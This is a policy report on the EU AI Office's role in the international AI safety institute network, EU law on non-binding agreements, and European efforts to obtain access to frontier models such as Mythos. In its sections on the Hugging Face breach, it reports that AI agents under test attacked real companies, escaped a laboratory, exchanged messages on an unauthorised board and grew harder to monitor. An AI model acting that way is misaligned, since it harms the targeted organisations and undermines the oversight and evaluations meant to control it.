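If the AI Office, INESIA, the German institute and the new cyber capacity all tested the same model, much of their work would overlap. The imagined hacking test described earlier involved 40 attempts of ten hours each, or 400 hours of a model's working time, so four bodies running it would need 1,600 hours. Since computers can run many attempts at once, the greater burden might be on people. The developer would have to arrange access for four organisations, answer questions from each and trust them all with its secrets.

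Some repetition is worthwhile. In the same example, the first testers stopped each attempt after an hour and missed most of what the model could do. A second team using its own method might catch such an error. But repetition is wasteful when several teams build nearly identical tests because none knows what the others are doing. Secrecy makes this more likely in the fields where the case for national institutes is strongest.

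Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations at a conference in Brussels on 29 September 2026. mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026) reports that she also promised to keep pursuing an international agreement despite American opposition, and to keep applying the EU's own rules in the meantime. She did not propose merging or replacing the national bodies. They could start by sharing a list of planned tests, which would reveal overlaps without revealing results.

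### The same few experts

Creating more institutes would not increase the number of people qualified to staff them. One of the AI safety unit's early recruits came from the British institute and another from Google, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Job postings at the time offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the leading companies could earn millions. Most of the safety unit's 40 or so members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Cybersecurity is also the field in which Germany and France most want to hire.

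If Germany pays outside its public-sector pay scales, as Bitkom asks, it could compete seriously for the AI Office's contract staff, who already know the companies and the law. Many of them face a six-year limit in Brussels. The Union as a whole would gain little from moving a tester from Brussels to Berlin. It would gain more if higher pay brought people back from industry or from abroad, which is the better argument for letting national institutes set their own salaries.

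INESIA mostly avoids this competition by using people its members already employ, but those people have other work. One member, ANSSI, is due to supervise compliance with a delayed law that would extend cybersecurity duties to about 15,000 organisations once France adopts it. That work may delay evaluations of new models.

Evaluation is also becoming harder. Virkkunen said in October that evaluating the most advanced models now required very high levels of talent and expertise, and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission had therefore sent companies guidance on external evaluations along with its requests for information.

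### Delay

Germany signed the Seoul Statement in May 2024 and took more than two years to decide on an institute. France founded one faster but took another year to produce a roadmap. National institutes can at least start with the staff and buildings of existing agencies, and a government can create one without the agreement of the other 26 member states.

A new EU body with powers over developers would need legislation. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, although the Digital Omnibus, a narrower set of amendments, took about eight months. Funding can also delay joint projects. In October 2026 the organisers of a €30 billion scheme for seven AI computing centres postponed a deadline for the second time because member states needed to finish their national budgets.

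FAST is therefore the slowest of the options and the least likely to survive in its original form. Its contact points and list of cleared evaluators could come sooner, since governments could agree on them without giving anyone the power to stop a training run. The AI Office could then appoint those evaluators under its existing rules on independent experts, and they could bring experience of classified work to a test that the Commission can compel. Each government would still decide which of its secrets the evaluators could use.

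## Whether a supranational body can be a network member

France already has its own seat in the network, and Germany may follow. A critic of the Commission's seat could argue that the network is for governments only, that EU law does not let the Commission join on its own authority, or that separate seats for the Union and a member state cannot work. The network's texts are worded loosely enough that almost any public body could join. EU law sets a stricter test. The Union's long experience in other international bodies helps answer the practical objections.

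### What the network's texts allow

The network's mission statement of 21 November 2024, the closest thing it has to a founding document, describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" from nine states and the European Commission (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). This wording covers a body like the AI Office, which is not an institute. It also suited Australia, France and Kenya, which had no safety institute at the time.

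The drafters put the Commission on the list by name, so they must have thought it qualified, though a strict reader might object that it is not a government. The AI Office's mandate also comes partly from the AI Act, which the member states' governments helped to adopt. The drafters were not strict about legal form for other members either. CSIS noted that Singapore's institute belongs to a centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's to a government-funded research organisation.

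The mission statement also calls the members "technical organisations", which fits the AI Office less well. When CSIS compared the members' functions, the EU had the longest list and was the only member that investigated breaches of the law. But a technical organisation can have other duties, and the network has never asked the office to give up its own.

Official documents use different names for the European member. The mission statement calls it the European Commission, while NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the American fact sheet for the launch, calls it the European Union. The Commission's own release names the EU AI Office as the participant. In February 2026 NIST described the members as government bodies from "ten countries", with the EU among them. Counting the EU as a country looks like loose drafting rather than a claim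 about its status. In the same notice, NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, when the American centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

The choice of name has little legal effect. Article 47 of the Treaty on European Union gives the Union legal personality, and the Commission is one of its institutions. When the Commission takes a seat abroad, it normally acts for the Union. In this case, the AI Office does the work.

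### A network without admission rules

The network appears to have no charter, voting system or admissions procedure. Since the Seoul Statement did not cover leadership or voting, CSIS concluded in 2024 that members had equal standing by default and could act only by consensus or by opting in to a project. IAPS found no formal procedure for deciding eligibility, and thought the network was better understood as a gathering of entities than as a single entity. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed a secretariat that would manage admissions and draft terms of reference.

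Later announcements do not suggest that the members have filled these gaps. The UK government mentioned no charter when it became Network Coordinator in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' July meeting in Seoul, describes their guidance and future work but no membership rules.

By contrast, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an older group of governments that promotes responsible AI, opens membership to "countries and the European Union" in its *Terms of Reference* (2022). An applicant sends a letter of intent and confirms that it shares the values of the OECD's recommendation on AI. An executive council then assesses the applicant's commitment to those values and how active it has been.

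The lack of rules has helped the EU, because nobody had to decide whether a supranational body met a definition. But it also leaves the EU with no rule to cite if the other members want to change its status. IAPS proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute "or equivalent national bodies" would have full votes, countries with newer programmes would have fewer rights, and international organisations would be among the observers. On a literal reading, the EU would be an observer, because it is not a country and the AI Office is not a national body. IAPS probably did not intend this, since it also mentioned regional institutes representing many countries. Still, the EU would have reason to ask that any future charter name it explicitly.

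### Who may commit the Union

Even if the network's members welcome the Commission, EU law limits what it may agree to there. Article 17(1) of the Treaty on European Union makes the Commission responsible for representing the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy and some other cases. Article 16 gives policy-making to the Council, which also plans the Union's external action and keeps it consistent. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Council to authorise the negotiation and signature of binding international agreements. The treaties have no such procedure for non-binding arrangements, and the Court of Justice has considered in two cases how far the Commission may agree to them alone.

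The earlier dispute concerned guidelines that Commission officials and their American counterparts negotiated between 1999 and 2002. Under the guidelines, regulators on both sides would consult each other about planned technical rules, exchange data and look for unnecessary differences. Nobody signed the text, and the regulators declared only that they intended to apply it voluntarily. France asked the Court to annul the arrangement, arguing that such a detailed text amounted to a binding agreement, which only the Council could conclude.

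In *France v Commission* (2004), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against France. It held that whether a text is binding depends in principle on what the parties intended, and that the parties to the text at issue had plainly not intended to bind themselves. The network's mission statement is clearly non-binding by the same test, because its members say what they "aim" and "intend" to do without promising to do it.

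But the Court added that a text's lack of binding force is not enough to give the Commission the power to adopt it, because the Commission must still respect the division of powers between the institutions. In that case the Council had approved the action plan behind the guidelines, and the Commission had kept a committee of member states informed. The Commission had also argued that an administrative arrangement between officials was not an act of the Commission, so nobody could challenge it. That argument would be useful to the AI Office, but the Court left it open because France's case failed anyway.

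The later dispute was about money from Switzerland. Switzerland had agreed to help reduce economic disparities among the Union's members in return for access to an enlarged internal market, and after Croatia joined in 2013, Switzerland was ready to contribute another 45 million francs. The Council had invited the Commission to negotiate with Switzerland. When the talks succeeded, two members of the Commission signed a non-binding addendum on behalf of the Union without going back to the Council. The Commission argued that it was only representing a position the Council had already taken.

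The Court rejected this in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v Commission* (2016). Its reasoning had three steps:

- The power to represent the Union does not by itself include the power to sign a non-binding agreement with another country.
- Deciding whether to sign requires someone to weigh the Union's interests against those of the other country. That is policy-making, which belongs to the Council.
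- An earlier mandate to negotiate is not enough, because nobody can know the final text in advance. The Council has to check that the result still serves the Union.

The judges annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a valid decision replaced it, so that a dispute within the EU would not harm Switzerland.

In *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council of the European Union's lawyers advised that the Council must approve both the opening of talks with a particular partner and the signing of the resulting text. They applied this to both bilateral and multilateral texts, and to texts that a single institution or service enters into under its own name. If they are right, the Commission cannot avoid the rule by describing the network's member as the AI Office.

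This advice came from the Council's lawyers, whose side had won the case, and it goes further than the judgment. They wrote that signing a non-binding instrument is "always" an act of policy-making. The Court referred to agreements "such as" the one before it, which fixed a sum of money and formed part of a bargain over market access. A court might not reach the same conclusion about a statement in which ten laboratories and offices agree to compare their test methods.

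### The Council's approvals

The Commission has followed the Council's procedure for the main AI summits. Before the Bletchley summit, all delegations approved the negotiation and endorsement of its communiqué in a three-day written vote, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023).

The Seoul Statement, in which governments first announced their ambition to form a network, went through the same channel. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) records that on 8 May 2024 the Commission asked for approval to sign the statement and two other summit texts on behalf of the EU. The note, dated 13 May, does not include the Council's answer. The Council very probably agreed, because the note put the request on the list for approval without debate and the EU joined the statement eight days after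 the note.

On 19 November 2024, the day before the network's first meeting, the Commission told the Council of the European Union that it intended to take part in the Paris summit and endorse the resulting statements. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the delegations unanimously approved the final text on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) placed the New Delhi summit's declaration at the "2nd step" of the procedure for non-binding instruments. The two steps match the advice of the Council's lawyers.

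Approval can also come after a summit has ended. GPAI held a ministerial summit in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024, and the Council approved the GPAI declaration on 19 December (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2024).

All these approvals concern summit declarations. The network's mission statement is a separate text, written six months after the Seoul Statement, and under the 2016 judgment an approval does not cover a document that did not exist when it was given. The Commission therefore needed either a further Council decision or a good argument that the judgment did not apply. It could argue that the mission statement commits no money, settles no bargain and covers work the AI Office already does under EU law. The arrangement also resembles the American guidelines of 2002, under which officials were to cooperate voluntarily on technical matters. But the network's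 members include the governments with the strongest interest in how the EU treats American companies, so the decision to work with them is not purely technical, and asking the Council would have been safer.

Even if the Commission acted without approval, its seat is in little practical danger. A challenger normally has two months to bring an action to annul an EU measure, counted from the measure's publication or from the day the challenger learned of it. For any government that read the mission statement when it appeared, that period ended in early 2025. France, which brought the 2002 case and supported the Council in the Swiss one, agreed to the same mission statement as a member of the network.

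A broad reading of the 2016 judgment would cause more trouble for the network's everyday work. In July 2026 the members completed a guide to good practice for outside evaluators, on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. If every such document needed two Council decisions, the AI Office would often be the last member to agree. The Commission ought to take a joint statement on how much risk is acceptable to the Council, because ministers would need to weigh the Union's interests against America's, but advice on how to log a test run hardly requires that.

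### Seats in other international bodies

The Union has held similar seats in other international bodies for decades. The European Commission has been a member of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, since it was founded in 1989. The Commission also helped found the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes technical guidelines for testing medicines, in 1990. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, changed its constitution so that the European Community, the Union's predecessor, could join in 1991.

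| Body | European seat | EU states with their own seats | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation network | European Commission, through the AI Office | 1 (France) | No published rules |
| FATF | European Commission | 14 | Consensus |
| ICH | European Commission | None | Consensus where possible, otherwise a vote |
| FAO | European Union | 27 | Votes, which either the Union or its member states cast |

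FATF's membership is the most similar to the AI network's. Fourteen EU states sit beside the Commission, while the other 13 have no seat of their own and belong instead to Moneyval, a regional body linked to FATF. This uneven arrangement has lasted for decades, which suggests that France's position in the AI network is unusual but manageable. Such a split also does not need a principle behind it, since the 14 states with FATF seats are the current EU members that joined before the 2004 enlargement.

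ICH, which is closer in subject to the AI network, brings together regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, and drug industry associations to agree on how to run clinical trials or test a drug's stability, for example. The Commission sits there as a regulator because it authorises many new medicines for the whole Union, and the European Medicines Agency supplies much of the expertise. The members agree on how to produce the evidence, and each regulator then makes its own decision about a drug. The AI Office could treat the network's test methods in the same way. However, the public authorities among ICH's founders are all regulators, so the Commission does not stand out there as it does in the AI network.

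FAO has the most explicit rules, because its members vote. The Union and its member states never vote on the same item. Before a meeting, the Union declares whether it or the states are competent for each agenda item. When the Union votes, it casts as many votes as it has member states entitled to vote at that meeting. The system prevents double counting, but it has caused disputes over who is competent. In 1996 the Court annulled a Council decision that had let the member states, rather than the Community, vote on an FAO agreement about fishing vessels.

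International work on AI safety has a precedent for seating the EU alongside its member states. The UK Government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the AI Office, as the EU's nominee to the panel that advises on the report. France and Germany have their own nominees, and the EU appears in a column headed "Country".

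### Double weight

Outsiders could complain that France is represented twice, through its own seat and partly through the Commission's. The EU and its member states hold two of the ten seats, or 20%. If Germany joined, they would hold three of eleven, or about 27%.

Having a French seat as well as the EU's would matter if the members voted. Under consensus, one objection is enough to stop a decision, so the French seat does not add to Europe's power to block. If members opt in to projects, an extra European member mostly means more people to do the work. Members published three papers around the Seoul meeting of July 2026. INESIA, the French institute, wrote the one on what evaluators should do first when they are short of time and money, and the Singaporean and Canadian institutes wrote the others. French authorship does not seem to have disadvantaged any other member.

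The objection to double seats would become serious if the network adopted formal voting. The members could then copy the FAO's rule that the Union and its member states never vote on the same item, or let the Commission keep its seat but not vote when France votes. CSIS suggested instead that members' influence should depend on the money, staff and expertise they contribute. That would weaken the objection, since a second European member would gain influence only by contributing more.

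EU law also limits how far France can use its seat to pursue a separate policy. In 2010 the Court found that Sweden had broken its duty of loyal cooperation by proposing on its own that an international treaty restrict a chemical while the Union was working on a common strategy. France can presumably argue in the network that a one-hour hacking test is too short, even if the AI Office disagrees, because that is a scientific question. Its legal position would be weaker if it supported a common risk threshold that conflicted with the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

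The Union's other 26 states have too little weight in the network because they can reach it only through the Commission. The AI Office has to coordinate with them, but that does not give a Polish evaluator, for example, a part in designing the members' tests.

Giving all 27 EU states seats would be worse for the other members. The network has eight members other than the Commission and France. If every EU state joined and the Commission stayed, the EU and its states would hold 28 of 36 seats, or 78%, and many of the new members would have no testing team to send. A Commission seat avoids this while giving every state some connection to the work. The Commission could strengthen that connection by including national experts in its delegation, as it does in ICH. A German or Spanish specialist could then help design a test without their government having a seat.

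### Divided competence

A different objection is that the AI Office cannot speak for the Union on everything the network discusses. National security, for instance, remains the responsibility of the member states. If the network planned a hacking test based on a real power grid, the AI Office could offer staff and methods, but it could not promise data that belongs to the German cybersecurity agency.

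The objection is correct, but it limits what the AI Office can contribute, not whether it can be a member. The Union and its member states can share research on evaluation more easily than they can share regulation. Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Union's research activities must not prevent member states from carrying out their own. The AI Office and INESIA can therefore both work on test methods without first deciding which has the right to.

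Secret material would also be hard to share in a network made up only of states. IAPS suggested that institutes share methods for evaluating national security risks only with partners that already exchange intelligence and have suitable security. Such a rule would probably exclude some current state members as well as the AI Office. A smaller group can run those tests, as governments already do in other fields, while all ten members work on methods that are safe to share.

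FAO's declarations of competence would be too elaborate for a group that does not vote. At the start of each project, the AI Office would only need to state briefly what it can supply and which member states, if any, are contributing separately. Other members would then know whether an offer from the office also commits the French or German authorities.

### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

In 2026 Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI. Finland is an EU member and is represented in the present network only indirectly, while Norway belongs to neither. How the EU would fit into the new body depends mainly on that body's legal form.

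The founders of a voluntary forum could invite the Commission, as the network did, and the Commission could ask the Council to approve the founding text. The EU could join a treaty organisation only if the treaty allowed members that are not states, and many do not. It would also have to follow the full procedure of Article 218. There is a precedent in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that the EU and Norway signed on the same day in September 2024.

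A treaty that regulated the most capable models could also leave Finland with less freedom than Norway. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. An agreement on inspecting general-purpose models might well do that, because the AI Act already sets rules for evaluating them. Finland could advocate for the new body, but the Union would probably have to negotiate at least the parts of the treaty on inspections.

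Nuclear inspection offers a possible model. The Union is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Euratom, the European nuclear community, has its own inspectors and a safeguards agreement with the agency. The agency's inspectors use Euratom's work but verify the results themselves. An AI monitoring body could similarly ask the AI Office to obtain documents or access from a company, then check the evaluation independently. Finland could not offer that access on its own, because under the AI Act only the Commission can compel a provider to open a general-purpose model to evaluators.

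## Who gets access to the most capable models

A power to compel access is useful only if it gets models tested sooner or more thoroughly than an agreement would. The British institute, which has no such power, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The EU first received a Mythos model that September, after months of negotiation, and it went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office.

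### Mythos in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public, because it thought the model would be too useful to attackers. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counted 12 American technology companies in the inner circle, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

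The British institute published its test results for Mythos within six days of the announcement. The results indicated that Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models, though the institute could not say for certain whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

European agencies knew much less. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. ENISA would not comment on whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office had a regular dialogue with the company under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not confirm whether those talks covered Mythos.

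Observers disagreed about the reason. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU was left out because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, where it would have faced binding duties. The Decoder put more weight on Europe's lack of a body that could match the technical level of the British institute, which had more than 100 technical staff and had already tested three leading models before launch. It did not think Anthropic was unwilling to cooperate, since the company had signed the Code.

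Developers showed signs of reluctance even before Mythos. In March, an AI Office official complained that the larger providers were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The missing information included the training data summary that the Act already required.

### OpenAI's offer and the talks with Anthropic

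In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its new model for security work. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, welcomed the offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He contrasted it with the Commission's "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, which had produced "good exchanges" but no access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Anthropic's Mythos, Regnier did not answer directly.

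Semafor, an American news site, reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, which goes further than anything the Commission said in public. It is unclear whether the Commission had formally requested access, and a company can keep a regulator waiting without refusing a formal request.

OpenAI's offer was part of its "EU Cyber Action Plan". According to the American broadcaster KFGO, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states to explain the plan. He promised wider access to defensive tools for "trusted actors". OpenAI may also have seen a commercial opening, because European banks wanted such tools and the French developer Mistral was reportedly talking to them about supplying one.

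The Commission had not decided who would use GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the office's wider department as possible recipients. When Politico asked how the Commission would keep the wrong people from getting access, he said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos model after learning that it had found weaknesses in systems on which European banks and governments relied, the technology news site The Next Web reported. No European institution could see what the model had found. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, according to *Anthropic opens Mythos*, a German report by heise online. Anthropic had repeatedly justified restricting access by citing the model's skill at finding flaws and the damage someone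 could do with it.

At the end of the month Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency to use the model. The next day Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so, and that each would have to meet Anthropic's conditions. Anthropic had prepared the expansion with its partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the American government.

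The choice of ENISA has two possible explanations. ENISA helps defend networks and cannot fine Anthropic under the AI Act, so a company nervous about its regulator would prefer it to the AI Office. But Glasswing exists to repair software, which made ENISA the natural EU body to invite.

### The American order and ENISA's access

On 12 June, less than two weeks after the offer, Anthropic said that the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer models, on national security grounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission added that emergency measures against the risks of advanced models should not discriminate against partners.

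The White House later eased its restrictions on foreign access, but the position of foreign institutions seeking Mythos remained unsettled. The EU and Anthropic were still arguing about the type and scope of ENISA's access. In July the Commission published its action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations that relied on negotiated access to American models.

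ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. Regnier announced on 10 September that the agency was testing it and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

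ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version. The British institute did not get it either, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg.

It is also uncertain how much ENISA can do with the models it has. Glasswing partners use Mythos to look for flaws in software, but a full evaluation of the model might need the deeper access that the Commission can demand for its own tests. The Commission did not say whether Anthropic had granted ENISA that access.

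The AI Office may have learned something from ENISA's work, because the agency supports the Commission department that houses the office. But all the access that the Commission confirmed in September was ENISA's, and the AI Office, which has the legal power to evaluate models, had no publicly confirmed access of its own.

### The first requests for information

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a written reply that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", Agence Europe reported. Within weeks, the Commission used its power to request information. As far as is publicly known, it has not used its power to require access to models.

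The AI Office sent its first requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was close to the recipients. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests on 26 August.

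The spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The requests included questions about copyright and training data, and a separate set on safety and security went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission did not name the recipients.

The safety questions covered four matters, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm:

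- how the company prevents people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- what access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does about the safety recommendations those evaluators make
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

Two of the four concern outside evaluators. The office was checking whether companies let these evaluators test their models properly, which takes far fewer staff than if the office tested the models itself. If a company replied that its evaluators had two days to test a version with every safeguard switched on, the office would have a specific weakness to pursue.

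Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding, and for model providers this is the better reading. Article 91 of the AI Act, which governs requests about models, does not provide for optional requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. Lawfare's legal analysis *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets the articles the same way. There is some confusion because the document was headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, and companies may ignore simple requests about AI systems. Here, "simple" probably means only that the Commission did not adopt a formal decision before sending the request.

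Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had replied and that the office was still analysing their answers. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, a post that had been vacant in April.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The requests followed a summer in which models under test attacked real companies. In August, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents running on two OpenAI models had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages on an unauthorised board. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

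At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to a news report on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. To outsiders the EU seemed to be doing nothing, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

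In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an AI incident tracker's summary of that report, said that the AI Office sent requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. But Virkkunen's statements at the time described August's general questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The specific questions about the incidents seem to have come later.

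The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

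Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act required, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Even when a request for information is binding, a developer can disclose only what it knows. A developer that has not noticed its agents passing messages to each other could answer every question honestly and still omit that important fact. An outside team with access to the model or the test records might find it.

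The Commission could run such an evaluation under Article 92, but none was publicly known by early December 2026. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always requested information first and could open investigations afterwards. Later in November, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in an open letter to support the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results.

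Nobody has announced an evaluation. The office would have had to consult the AI Board before starting one, and Uuk's account of the Board's 18 November meeting does not mention such a consultation. This is weak evidence that no evaluation has begun, since the office could have consulted the members in writing and in confidence.

### The Act's reach before release

The breach also exposed a doubt the New York Times had raised about whether the Act covers testing before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were still contesting the point in October.

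Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before then.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the rules. The OpenAI agents reached the real world by accidentally escaping from a laboratory, so their case does not fit this definition well.

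Judging by its other provisions, the Act covers at least some of what happens before a model's release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Under the preamble, they should evaluate a model before it first reaches the market. Their duty to notify the European Commission also begins during development, according to the Commission's enforcement guidance.

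The provisions are consistent if the duties apply to a model that the provider sells or is about to sell, but also cover how the provider built it. No court has tested this reading. Suppose a company tests a model in July, its agents escape, and it releases the model in Europe in September. The Commission could then ask what went wrong in July and whether the company had fixed the cause. If the company had abandoned the model in August, the Commission would find it much harder to apply the rules, even though the July incident was just as serious.

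The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. If customers could already use one of the two OpenAI models, testing it again in July was not testing before release. An updated version of that model might also fall outside the exemption, because the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* treats the stages of a model's development as one model. The exemption could therefore apply to only one of the two models involved in the attack.

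A model may count as placed on the EU market without a public launch. The Decoder reports that, under the EU's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model counts if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A company that used an unreleased model to run part of its European chatbot would probably meet the first condition. Supplying a model for free can also count if the company does so in the course of business. One could therefore argue that Anthropic placed Mythos 5 on the EU market by giving it to selected European users.

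The Code of Practice goes further than the Act's text. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to assess a model's risks and protect the model throughout its life cycle. They also promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that the model was involved. On an ordinary reading, that promise covers an attack during testing.

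But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. To fine a signatory that broke the promise, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act. The developer could argue that it had promised more than the law required.

The New York Times was right to be cautious about a model that nobody outside the company could yet use, but its doubt does not apply to tests on a model already for sale. The Commission has acted as if the Act applied to the incidents, and Virkkunen said companies always had to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic did report them, but a company may do that to stay on good terms with its regulator without accepting that the law requires it to.

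The Hugging Face breach also happened before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI could object to a penalty on that ground, whatever the Act says about testing. An incident after 2 August 2026 would make a simpler case.

### Why the EU waited longer than Britain

The timing of the Commission's powers explains much of the delay up to July. Until 2 August it could not fine a company for refusing access, and Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so Anthropic had a good argument that the Act did not yet apply. The timing explains less of what followed, when ENISA still obtained Mythos 5 by agreement and still did not get 5.1. The prospect of a formal demand may have strengthened the Commission's bargaining position over the summer, but Anthropic had made its offer in May, more than two months before such a demand was possible.

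There is direct evidence that American policy caused part of the delay between June and September, since the Commerce Department's order interrupted negotiations that had already produced an offer. Semafor also reported that three Japanese banks received Mythos after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, which suggests that diplomacy could influence access. But the order came too late to explain the EU's position in April and May, and a general American objection to foreign testers would not explain why the British institute could test Mythos Preview from the start.

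Security probably mattered too. Anthropic limited access because it feared misuse, and an EU body with many staff and several sites would have to show it could guard the model. In May Regnier could not or would not say how the Commission would do that. The long dispute over the type and scope of ENISA's access is consistent with a disagreement about security, but neither side has said security was the obstacle.

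Staffing is harder to connect to the companies' decisions. The British institute had many more technical staff and had completed tests before, and Anthropic could expect useful results from it within days. But OpenAI offered the Commission a model in May despite the AI Office's shortage of testers. A small team more clearly limits what the EU can learn from a model than which models companies will share.

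OpenAI made that offer less than three months before the fines began, and the AI Office was among the possible recipients. The offer is also evidence against the claim that developers will not show a capable model to a body that can fine them. Anthropic's choice of ENISA and the hesitation of large providers in March fit the claim better, though both have other explanations. Companies seem to differ, and the same company may treat a cyber-defence agency differently from an enforcement office.

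Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows that a good relationship with a developer does not guarantee access to its models. Britain's institute had tested the first Mythos quickly and published its findings, but according to Bloomberg it did not receive the new version. It had no legal means to demand access. The Commission may have such means if a company sells a model in the EU, but it has not yet tried to use them.

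## What membership has changed in technical evaluation

The network's joint tests used models that developers had already released, so members did not need special access. The tests offered the AI Office a chance to practice running evaluations and to influence how other governments measure the same models. The office got some practice in 2025, when it ran hacking tests with two other members. There is little sign that it has shaped the network's methods, apart from a statement of principles that it coordinated with the United Kingdom in 2024.

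### Six criteria for assessing risk

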